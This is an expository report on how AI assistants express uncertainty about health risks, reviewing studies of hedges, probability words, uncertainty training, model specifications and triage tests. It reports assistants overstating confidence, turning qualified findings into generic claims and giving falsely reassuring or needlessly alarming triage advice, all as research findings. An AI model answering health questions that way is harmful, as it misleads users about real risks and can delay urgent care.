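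People may not check whatever the assistant leaves unmarked. Another participant said they would never verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. The same may have happened with the shaded words, and it is most dangerous when a model is confidently wrong. The test was also small and not about health. Participants were aged 18 to 26, and their task was to look for errors, which few people do when they ask about a rash.

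### A general disclaimer

Developers can also put the same warning on every conversation, as OpenAI does with "ChatGPT can make mistakes". A German research team tested such a warning in October 2023. They asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles, whose long-term effects are not fully known. Everyone read the same chat between a user and an invented chatbot, but half first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its answers might suffer.

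The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but by less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count. People's general attitude to chatbots predicted their ratings far better than the disclaimer did. More than half the participants failed a question about what they had been told, which suggests that many had skimmed or forgotten the warning. Excluding those participants did not change the result.

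Unlike the hedges in the other experiments, this disclaimer was about the chatbot in general and gave no reason to doubt any particular sentence. The experiment shows that a general warning barely changes trust. Because the chatbot's information was correct, the experiment couldn't test whether such a warning would help someone catch a mistake.

In February 2024 the same team showed 1,059 other adults the same information, attributed either to the chatbot or to a human scientist. On a seven-point scale, people rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also found the information more credible when it was attributed to the scientist. The experiments on vaccines and statistics may therefore not apply to assistants, because their speakers were officials, manufacturers or journalists. The same range or hedge might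 damage a source more if people trust it less to begin with, or less if they already expect it to be unsure. The German team did not vary hedges and speakers together, so we can't tell from their results which is true.

People also rated the source as more objective and trustworthy when the text appeared bit by bit, as in a live chat, than when it appeared all at once. Most assistants present their answers bit by bit, so they may gain some trust for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

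### What "it's unclear" leaves unclear

"It's unclear whether this supplement harms the liver" could mean that scientists don't know or that the assistant doesn't. Kim and colleagues asked participants why they thought the AI had expressed uncertainty. Among people who had seen impersonal hedges like this one, 51.5% thought the question was hard or the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information, and 7.4% blamed the AI's limitations. Among those who had seen "I'm not sure", 41.3% blamed the question or the information, and 20.7% blamed the AI's limitations.

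The wording shifted people's interpretation only slightly in the expected direction. Even after "I'm not sure", twice as many people attributed the uncertainty to the question or the sources as to the AI. A few suspected other motives, such as avoiding legal liability or following a rule against giving medical advice. People who take a hedge as legal boilerplate have little reason to act on it.

All eight questions had known answers. Doctors know that someone who has never had chickenpox can't get shingles, so "There is uncertainty" would misdescribe the science. An assistant that expresses its own doubt impersonally can make settled medicine look disputed, much as the CDC's new text did for vaccines and autism. When the science is unsettled, a first-person hedge wrongly suggests that someone else would know the answer.

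An assistant can avoid both problems by naming who doesn't know. For the supplement, it could write:

"Nobody knows whether this supplement harms the liver. Doctors have reported three cases of liver injury, but no study has compared users with non-users. I may have missed newer reports, so you could check the website of your country's medicines regulator."

The first two sentences are about the science and the last is about the assistant. None of the experiments tested a message that separates the two this way.

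| Experiment | Whose doubt it expressed | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure" | The AI's | Agreement, accuracy, willingness to rely on the AI |
| Kim and colleagues, "It's unclear" | Ambiguous | The same |
| Steyvers and colleagues | The AI's | Confidence in the answer, accuracy |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | The AI's, in figures or shading | Agreement, outside checking, accuracy |
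| Mei and colleagues | The system's, about particular claims | Speed and choice of checks |
| Sunscreen disclaimer | The researchers', about the chatbot's data | Trust and credibility |

None of these experiments varied the wording of a hazard and measured a real health decision. The participants who answered medical questions were paid and had no personal stake in the answers, and those in the sunscreen experiment were advising an imaginary friend. Someone who already takes the supplement may react differently to "I'm not sure", for instance by interpreting it as permission to continue.

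A study of real decisions about an uncertain hazard would also need a different measure of success, because researchers can count overreliance only when they know the right answer. For the supplement, researchers could test whether users understood that evidence was missing and whether they looked for more, and ask a month later whether those users were still taking the supplement.

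## How models put risk into words and what developers ask of them

Researchers placed the hedges in the experiments on "I'm not sure", but in ordinary use the model decides where to hedge. It also chooses between "unlikely" and "rare", or between "fairly certain" and "very uncertain". Researchers can test those choices by giving a model a known probability and checking which word it picks.

### Seven words for a chance, seven for its certainty

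Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested a setup in which a statistical program predicts a risk and a language model explains the prediction. Some programs give many estimates of the same risk, and the spread of those estimates shows how uncertain the prediction is. The researchers simulated 100 such predictions. For each, they set a most likely value between 5% and 95% and the amount of data supposedly behind it, then drew 100 estimates at random from the resulting distribution.

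The prompt then gave the model a short scenario, for instance that a patient might go into anaphylactic shock after taking a painkiller, followed by the estimates. The model had to pick one word or phrase from each of two lists. The likelihood list ran from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", with "about as likely as not" in the middle, and the certainty list ran from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". With six scenarios, ten settings for the randomness of the model's output and ten repeats, each of the nine models answered 60,000 times.

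The calibration score checks whether stronger words go with higher values. Suppose a model sees four predictions and answers like this:

| Most likely value | Word chosen |
|---|---|
| 5% | Very unlikely |
| 25% | Likely |
| 45% | Unlikely |
| 65% | Likely |

Five pairs of predictions received different words. In four of them, the stronger word went with the higher value. The exception is that 25% was "likely" while 45% was "unlikely". The share of correct pairs is therefore 4/5 (equal values would count as half). The researchers then multiply by a penalty for leaving words unused, which here is log 3 / log 7 because the model used three of the seven:

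0.8 × 0.56 = 0.45

The score for certainty works the same way, except that stronger words should go with predictions based on more data.

A model could score a perfect 1 for putting its likelihood words in the right order even if it called a 35% chance "exceptionally unlikely" and a 55% chance "unlikely". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore also compared the models' words with published numerical meanings. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and other models by 24 to 41.

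The table shows the four models with the best certainty scores after a correction explained below. Consistency is how often a model gave the same likelihood word for a repeated prompt.

| Model | Likelihood | Certainty, by amount of data | Certainty, by spread | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
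| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The other five models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They scored between 0.18 and 0.70 on likelihood and between 0.07 and 0.28 on certainty.

### Why the certainty scores are so low

Every model used only a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", whether the spread was wide or narrow. GPT-5.4 did this with perfect consistency, so a user who asked again would get the same uninformative phrase.

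Part of the low score comes from how the researchers first measured certainty. The spread of the estimates depends on both the amount of data and the value itself, since estimates near 5% have less room to vary than estimates near 45%. In this experiment, a prediction near 5% with a data score of 350 has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, while one near 45% with a data score of 950 has a standard deviation of about 1.6. A model that used the spread of the estimates to judge certainty would correctly rate the first prediction as more certain, but would lose points under the original scoring. When the researchers used variance, a standard measure of spread, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. A model that used only three of the seven phrases, always in the right order, would score 0.56.

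The penalty for unused phrases is also debatable. The widest spread in the experiment was a standard deviation of about 7 points, which hardly anyone would call "completely uncertain". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues accept that some of the models' caution may be appropriate, particularly in medical scenarios. But the models rarely chose a phrase like "highly certain" when the spread was narrowest, at under 1 point, though it would have been fair.

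The models did no better when they were given the most likely value and the amount of data, which left them nothing to calculate. The researchers conclude that the models have trouble choosing the words, not doing the arithmetic. Another possible reason is that the models learned from the numerical ranges climate scientists have published for the same likelihood words, whereas no scale for "somewhat certain" is as well known.

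The forced choice is the main limitation, as the researchers say. Assistants normally write long answers in their own words and can explain what a risk means or suggest what to do. The results also depend heavily on the word list. With five words instead of seven, GPT-5.4's likelihood score fell to 0.79, and no model scored above 0.24 on certainty. Most of the models were small, the predictions were artificial, and everything was in English. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.4.

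For drug side effects, the more serious limitation is that the lowest probability tested was 5%, which counts as "common" on the European leaflet scale. GPT-5.4's near-perfect likelihood score therefore doesn't show that it can choose a suitable word for liver injury that affects 2 in 1,000 users. Leaflet readers also tend to overestimate such small chances, whichever word they see.

An assistant can avoid the problem by giving the range when it has one. If trials show an injury rate between 1 and 4 in 1,000, a user learns more from those figures than from "somewhat certain", which the model might also use for a range of 1.6 to 2.5 in 1,000.

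### What models take "unlikely" and "possible" to mean

Models also have to interpret probability words, for instance when a user pastes in a doctor's letter. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to eleven such expressions, ten times each. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

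The models ranked the words much as people do, but gave higher numbers for nearly all of them. For "possible", the models averaged about 51 and people about 37. The gap was smaller for other words, averaging around 5 points across "likely" and "unlikely".

Petridis and colleagues warn that this could mislead users. If a model estimates a 20% chance and writes "side effects are unlikely", a reader may think of 15% and feel safer than the estimate warrants. They suspected the shift was larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the extra shift was only about 2 points and the evidence for it was borderline.

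The warning is plausible, but the effect is small compared with the differences between readers, and it depends on which people the models are compared with. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (discussed below) compared four older models with people in medical studies. The averages were almost the same for "unlikely" (19% for models, 18% for people) and differed in the opposite direction for "possible" (30% for models, 43% for people). People disagree so much about what "possible" means that an assistant would do better to avoid it.

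Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Four of the smaller models averaged more than 25 points, the error they would have had by answering "50" every time. Even the best result would be a large error for a rare harm, because it could turn a 0.2% risk into 4.7%, more than 20 times as high. The test used whole numbers, so it could not measure how models handle risks as small as 0.2%.

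Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but did not bring them closer to people's. It sometimes caused new mistakes. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, once reversed the scale in its reasoning and gave "impossible" a 90% chance. Each type of question had one fixed wording, so other wordings might give somewhat different numbers.

### Fewer numbers for frightened users

Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, wrote questions a patient might ask about words such as "rare" and "common", varying whether the condition was mild or severe and whether the patient sounded anxious. In March 2025, they put 800 questions to each of four assistants and counted how often the answer contained no numerical interpretation of the word.

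The figures for calm questions below are calculated from the published overall and anxious rates, on the assumption that half the questions were anxious.

| Assistant | No number, calm question | No number, anxious question |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 89% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 94% |
| Grok 2.0 | 61% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 43% |

Claude also left out the number more often when the condition was severe, in about 39% of answers compared with 23% for mild conditions. Anxious users got answers that were 69% longer and slightly easier to read. Longer answers may comfort people, but Steyvers and colleagues found that they can also make people more confident in an answer than they should be.

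An assistant might leave out a number because it can't know what a particular doctor meant by "rare", or because a figure might alarm someone who is already upset. The first reason applies equally to calm users, so it doesn't explain why anxiety makes such a difference. The second is doubtful because people usually take words like "rare" to mean a higher chance than the official definitions do, so a correct number would often reassure them.

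The number has to be correct, though. When Jackson and colleagues required the assistants to give one, their numbers were far higher than those on the European leaflet scale.

| Word | Top of the European band | Average of the four assistants | Lowest and highest assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.1% | 4.2% | 1.6% and 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 1% | 11.8% | 9.5% and 15.0% |
| Common | 10% | 36.2% | 16.5% and 65.5% |

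The assistants' average estimate for "rare" is 42 times the top of the band. The average layperson is further off, by a factor of at least 100, but a user who asks an assistant what "rare" means on a leaflet might still be told 4 in 100 when the manufacturer meant at most 1 in 1,000. The assistants' estimates also differed from one another. For "common", Claude's was 16.5% and Gemini's was 65.5%.

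In 33 of the 40 combinations of assistant and word, the number changed significantly with the severity of the condition or the tone of the question. Severity could justify a change, since severe side effects tend to be less frequent than mild ones, but a frightened tone is not evidence of how often a side effect occurs.

All four models are old, and newer ones may give numbers more readily. The models were also interpreting a word on its own, whereas an assistant that looks up the leaflet can find the frequency the manufacturer intended.

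### Stated confidence in seven languages

A model may also express confidence in its own answer, which is a different task from describing a drug's risk. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, researchers at the University of Edinburgh tested 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They compared four signs of confidence: the probability the model assigned internally to its answer, how often it gave the same answer in ten attempts, the hedge it wrote, and the percentage it stated when asked how confident it was.

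The researchers converted hedges into numbers by having speakers of each language mark the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase conveyed. They then checked how well each sign of confidence matched the share of correct answers.

The internal probabilities matched best and the stated percentages matched worst. Models tended to give round figures such as 25%, 50% and 75%. Some stated less than 25% confidence on questions with four options, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

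Numbers generally describe a risk to readers better than words do, but only if someone has measured the risk. A model's "I'm 75% sure" looks as precise as "75 in 100 patients", but the figure may have little connection to how often the model is right.

Internal probabilities are not a simple solution either, because they were much less useful when the researchers removed the answer options. In that test, which is closer to a real conversation, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 54 percentage points for internal probabilities and 49 for hedges. Both results are very poor, though the models were fairly small.

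Calibration was best in English, significantly better than in every other language except French. Italian and Hindi speakers attached more confidence to the least certain phrases than speakers of the other five languages did, and Japanese speakers attached less confidence to the most certain ones. The differences between languages are tentative, because the phrases were not exact translations and only seven to ten people per language gave usable ratings. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a hedge tested on Americans will work the same way in Japanese.

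### Training hedges to match a model's confidence

If models hedge badly by default, developers could train them to do it better. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, developed a method called faithful uncertainty tuning. It uses the variation in a model's own answers as a measure of its confidence:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
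2. For each answer, work out what share of the other answers don't contradict it.
3. Add a hedge that matches that share, such as "possible" for 40% to 55%, "very likely" for 80% to 90% and "certain" for more than 90%.
4. Train the model on the hedged answers, so that it learns to produce the right hedge at the first attempt.

The method needs no answer key because it compares how sure a model's answer sounds with how consistently the model gives that answer. The score is 1 minus the gap between the two. If a model names a film's director without hedging but gives that name in only 3 of 10 attempts, the gap is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the answer scores 0.3. A model scores 1 overall if its hedges match its consistency exactly, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated to it.

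On a set of trivia questions, the 13-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo2 scored 0.52 before training. Asking it to express uncertainty raised the score to 0.58, and the training raised it to 0.78. The share of questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%.

Some of the trained model's answers would be confusing in a health conversation. When a model's answers to a question vary a lot, the method attaches "impossible" or "almost impossible" to each of them, and the trained model used one of these phrases in 54% of its answers. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it named someone and called that person "unlikely" to be the director. If a model named a different organ each time someone asked what a supplement damages, then after this training it could write "It is impossible that it damages the liver". A user would take that as reassurance, when the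 model's inconsistency supports only "I don't know." A developer could fix this problem by choosing other phrases for low confidence, and Eikema and colleagues found that the method also works with a different set of hedges.

A model can answer a health question consistently when the medical evidence is weak, or inconsistently when it is strong. Suppose that hundreds of web pages repeat the claim that a herbal supplement damages the liver, all based on the same three case reports. A model trained on those pages may answer "yes" ten times out of ten. To reflect that consistency faithfully, it would have to write "It is certain that the supplement damages the liver". A weak model might give mixed answers about whether antibiotics cure the common cold and so write "possible", although doctors know they don't.

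Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with their method can still be confidently wrong. The method trains a model to report its beliefs honestly, but leaves the correctness of those beliefs to earlier training. Even a model that had correct beliefs and reported them honestly would also need to describe the evidence. It might say, "Doctors have reported three cases, and nobody has compared users with non-users," and be entirely sure of that statement. A hedge trained by this method could then show whether the model reliably remembers the three reports. The researchers tested the method only on short trivia answers, so it isn't known how well it would work in a paragraph that mixes several claims.

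### Findings stated without limits

Models can also mislead without using a probability word. For example, "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" doesn't specify in how many patients, by how much or in which study. Linguists call this kind of categorical statement a generic. Scientists often write generics too.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense ("statins reduced…") or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Both the people and the models rated on five-point scales how broadly each conclusion applied and how credible it was.

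| Group | How broadly generics apply, compared with laypeople | Credibility of generics, compared with laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

All these differences are statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that laypeople would read the claims most broadly, but both models went further.

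When people were asked how best to report a significant, medium-sized treatment effect, only 6% chose the generic claim "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic claim 52% of the time. It explained in one answer that hedging with "might" can "dilute the message" for non-experts. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did.

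The models gave ratings rather than answers to users, and each gave only 50 sets of responses. But ChatGPT-5's preference fits earlier work, cited by Peters and colleagues, in which models replaced qualified claims with generics when they summarised scientific texts. An assistant that summarises three case reports as "this supplement damages the liver" would make the same kind of change.

ChatGPT-5's objection to "might" has some merit, and many of the human participants also disliked the word. One wrote that you don't need a study to say that something might work. Across all groups, hedged claims seemed slightly less credible than generics, by 0.14 points. Past-tense claims seemed slightly more credible than generics, by 0.05 points, and narrower in scope. An assistant can therefore use the past tense to be specific without overgeneralizing. For example, "Three people developed liver injury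 after taking this supplement" is definite about what happened and doesn't extend it to other users. However, some participants worried that the past tense might suggest a treatment had stopped working, and nobody in this experiment rated reports of harm like this one.

### What developers ask for

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit harm from a model's mistakes. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's commentary on an earlier version, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, which in the Spec means a default rather than a firm rule.

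OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

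The honesty value gives no reason to prefer one phrasing of an uncertain hazard, since "it may harm the liver", "1 to 4 in 1,000" and "the evidence is three case reports" could all satisfy it. Its wording also refers to the *model's* uncertainty, and a model that is certain the evidence on a supplement is weak has no uncertainty of its own to report. The value of human agency is a better reason to describe the evidence, because a user told only that "it may harm the liver" has little to base a choice on.

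*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judges the new version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Uncertain hazards are among those hard cases. A model can answer with a plain "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism, but that answer would be wrong for a question about the harms of a new drug that few people have taken.

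Writing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully meet the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026). The same article compares OpenAI's approach with that of Anthropic, which guides Claude with written principles it calls a constitution. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI published in March, before the October revision, to measure how well its models follow the Spec.

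### How OpenAI grades health answers

OpenAI has a separate test for health called HealthBench. The online digest Rosa Del Mar (2026) describes it as about 5,000 realistic health conversations with some 49,000 grading criteria written by physicians. It also says OpenAI is working on models that communicate uncertainty better when medical evidence or consensus is limited. That aim is closer to an evidence quality statement than anything in the honesty value, because it concerns the state of medical knowledge as well as the model's own uncertainty.

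dig.watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports what the company expects of a good health answer. It should recognise when more context is needed, explain uncertainty "without overstating confidence", and help people understand when to seek care. By OpenAI's account, GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users of ChatGPT can use, now performs about as well as the company's frontier reasoning models on some of its most demanding health tests.

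Answers don't earn points under any of these aims simply for giving a number, a range or a statement about the quality of the evidence. Physicians wrote the criteria for particular conversations, so an answer might earn points for stating an absolute risk in one conversation and for advising the user to call an ambulance in another. The overall score combines all these points, so a rise in it can't show whether a model has become better at describing weak evidence.

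A more specific test would be easy to design. Physicians could write pairs of questions about hazards that sound the same but differ in their evidence, such as a link that researchers have looked for in many large studies without finding and one that nobody has studied. A model would pass only if its two answers made the difference clear. A grader could check whether the answer about the liver drug gives the central figure and both ends of the range, and whether the answer about the supplement is free of invented figures. The test would still not measure what a worried user understood from the answers.

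## What laypeople get when they ask assistants about their health

HealthBench grades what a model writes, and researchers chose the questions in the acetaminophen test. In ordinary use, a layperson writes the question, often in a few words, and then has to interpret the answer. Either step can go wrong even when the model has the medical facts right.

### Short questions about cancer screening

In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI using a cross-sectional study*, Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot answers with guidelines for evidence-based health information. The questions were about screening (testing people who have no symptoms) with mammograms for breast cancer or the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Screening can find a cancer early, but it also causes false alarms and finds some cancers that would never have done harm.

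Raters scored the answers with two checklists. The broader one, MAPPinfo, includes items such as named authors and suitable graphics, which chatbot answers rarely have. The narrower one, ebmNucleus, concentrates on what a person needs to know to make a decision. It gives up to three points for each of these items:

- the benefits and harms that matter to patients
- figures for those benefits and harms
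- whom a probability applies to (a "10% chance" means little without an age group and a period)
- the quality of the evidence
- what a test result means

To get full marks on the last item, an answer had to give the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 9 of them but also gives a positive result to 91 healthy women. Then only 9 of the 100 women with a positive result have cancer. An answer that says the test "detects 90% of cancers" is correct, but a woman who has just had a positive result could easily take it to mean she has a 90% chance of cancer.

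In the first of two studies, the researchers wrote their own questions and varied how informed the questions were. To cover the quality of the evidence, for example, they asked for an estimate in the least informed version and about the quality of the studies in the most informed one. Informed questions got much better answers, but even with these, ChatGPT and Gemini scored less than half of the maximum, and Mistral's Le Chat did only somewhat better.

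In the second study, 300 adults each asked one of the same three models up to four questions about screening. Half of their questions had seven words or fewer. When they had no help, the answers they received scored about 17% of the maximum on MAPPinfo and 13% on ebmNucleus (roughly 3.5 of 27 points).

The other half of the participants first read a short reminder, the "OARS rule", to ask about their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how "steady" (likely) these were. Their questions were about one word longer on average, but the answers scored 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations higher on both checklists. The answers still fell well short of the guidelines.

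The scores were very low partly because the researchers told participants to find out about screening in general, while 18 of the 27 points on ebmNucleus depended on details of a particular test. The models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, are also old. The researchers scored only the answers, so we don't know whether participants who read the reminder understood screening any better afterwards.

Among people who got no reminder, those with more general experience of chatbots received better answers, but those who used chatbots more often for health questions received worse ones. These are only correlations, but they make it risky to assume that regular users will learn on their own to ask for absolute risks or evidence quality. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest that developers could build the OARS rule into the assistant's instructions, which would also help people who ignore advice on how to ask.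 They worry that automating this could leave users less involved in their own decisions. But people who don't know that screening has harms can probably get involved only if the assistant mentions those harms unprompted.

### Where the Oxford trial lost information

A person with a symptom has to describe it before an assistant can help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten invented medical scenarios, named the conditions that might explain each one, and chose one of five actions, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups had to consult a language model. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

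The table shows how often each model, and the people using it, got the answers right.

| Outcome | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario, names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
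| Participant chooses the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group named a relevant condition in a little under half of cases, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of people who used a model. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action. All four tended to choose something less urgent than the doctors had.

Some participants never gave the model all the important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Seven of these participants added symptoms later. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the model little room to suggest anything else.

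Participants also lost information when interpreting the models' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants then listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking relevant conditions from the models' suggestions. A list of possible causes expresses uncertainty honestly, but these participants had no good way to choose from it. One of them relied on tone, explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

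The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models, all now old, on questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended the right or an acceptable level of urgency in 88.7% of 150 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 82.0% and Grok 4.1 in 75.3%. In the 50 answers to high-risk questions, ChatGPT recommended too little urgency 8% of the time, Gemini 16% and Grok 22%.

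No laypeople took part in that test, and Bean and colleagues found that such tests poorly predict how well laypeople do with a model's help. In several cases a model scored over 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while under 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. Results were also better when a language model played the patient than when real people took part. Yet most research on health chatbots assesses their output, as did 184 of the 286 articles reviewed in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*. Repeating the Oxford trial with current models would be more useful than another set of exam scores, because newer models may be better at asking about symptoms that users leave out.

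### False reassurance and needless alarm

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. An assistant can recommend too little urgency, which gives false reassurance and can kill people, or too much, which causes needless alarm and mostly wastes their time. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these errors.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department now. The table gives the results for the most and least urgent cases.

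| Cases | Answers | False reassurance | Needless alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in the main test | 64 | 33 (52%) | Not possible |
| Textbook emergencies, such as stroke | 128 | 0 | Not possible |
| Cases suitable for monitoring at home | 128 | Not possible | 83 (65%) |

The 52% comes from only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so it isn't the share of all emergencies that ChatGPT Health would miss. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The false reassurance was also milder than it may sound, since all 33 wrong answers recommended seeing a doctor within two days.

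For the asthma attack, ChatGPT Health called the situation "not clearly life-threatening right now". That is hard to fault as a statement of fact, but like "no evidence of harm", it means only that danger is not obvious. A patient whose inhaler has stopped working needs to know whether anyone can rule danger out. For ketoacidosis, some answers called individual blood results "reassuring" even though the diagnosis is an emergency.

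Reassurance from others also had some influence. When the case mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms, the recommendation changed in 13% of borderline cases, compared with 3% otherwise. The doctors still considered nearly all of the changed recommendations acceptable.

ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 95% of the mildest cases when it was given only symptoms, and in 34% when it was also given test results. Most people asking from home have no test results. For a sore throat, though, it often recommended a check for strep, a bacterial infection, but not when the case included a negative strep test. Calling that needless alarm is a bit harsh, because most people would get the test by visiting a doctor.

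### How much of the error comes from the test

According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, OpenAI replied that the study doesn't reflect how people use the product, because it is meant for conversations with follow-up questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a related objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with and without the instruction to pick one of four letters.

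Across the four emergency cases, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers in the original format and in 50% of answers in their own words. But all the free answers counted as errors recommended care the same day. The scale had no category for that, so the graders recorded them as "within 24 to 48 hours". In 60% of the free answers, the advice to go to an emergency department depended on something the model asked the patient to check or report.

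An additional experiment with a similar asthma case gave the opposite result. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 answers when it could use its own words, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. With such large differences in both directions, neither 17% nor 52% is a dependable estimate of how often assistants miss emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health. In the original data, ChatGPT Health got one of the four emergencies wrong when the cases had no added details about friends, race or access to care.

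The criticism doesn't show that the assistants' advice was safe. Advice to get care today for an asthma attack that an inhaler can't control is much better than advice to get it within two days, but the person needs care immediately. The Oxford trial also somewhat weakens the argument that real users can have a conversation, because participants could write as many messages as they liked and still chose the wrong action more than half the time.

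Assistants have done better in other tests. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini both recognised all five emergencies, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one. Both assistants recommended more urgent care than necessary for a kidney infection. Five cases are too few to show that either assistant is safe.

Needless alarm may also be harder to notice than false reassurance, because people find warnings more believable. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults a conversation about chest discomfort. In one version the advice was to seek emergency care at once, and in another it was to treat acid reflux, because the details made a heart attack unlikely. Both were medically reasonable, but people rated the emergency advice as more credible, whether it came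 from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. An assistant that correctly reassures someone may therefore need to explain which details justify the reassurance.

### Confident wording, right or wrong

Users would cope better with errors if wrong answers were worded less confidently. In a study published in BMJ Open, researchers put 250 medical questions to five chatbots in February 2025 and had experts grade the answers. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the experts found problems in 49.6% of the answers, and serious ones in 19.6%. The chatbots refused only twice, and wrote almost everything in a confident tone with few caveats.

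The 49.6% figure is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the researchers designed the questions to push them towards misinformation. The models gave their best answers on vaccines and cancer and their worst on nutrition. A confident tone may have been appropriate for many of the vaccine answers but much less so for nutrition, where a cautious scientist would hedge more.

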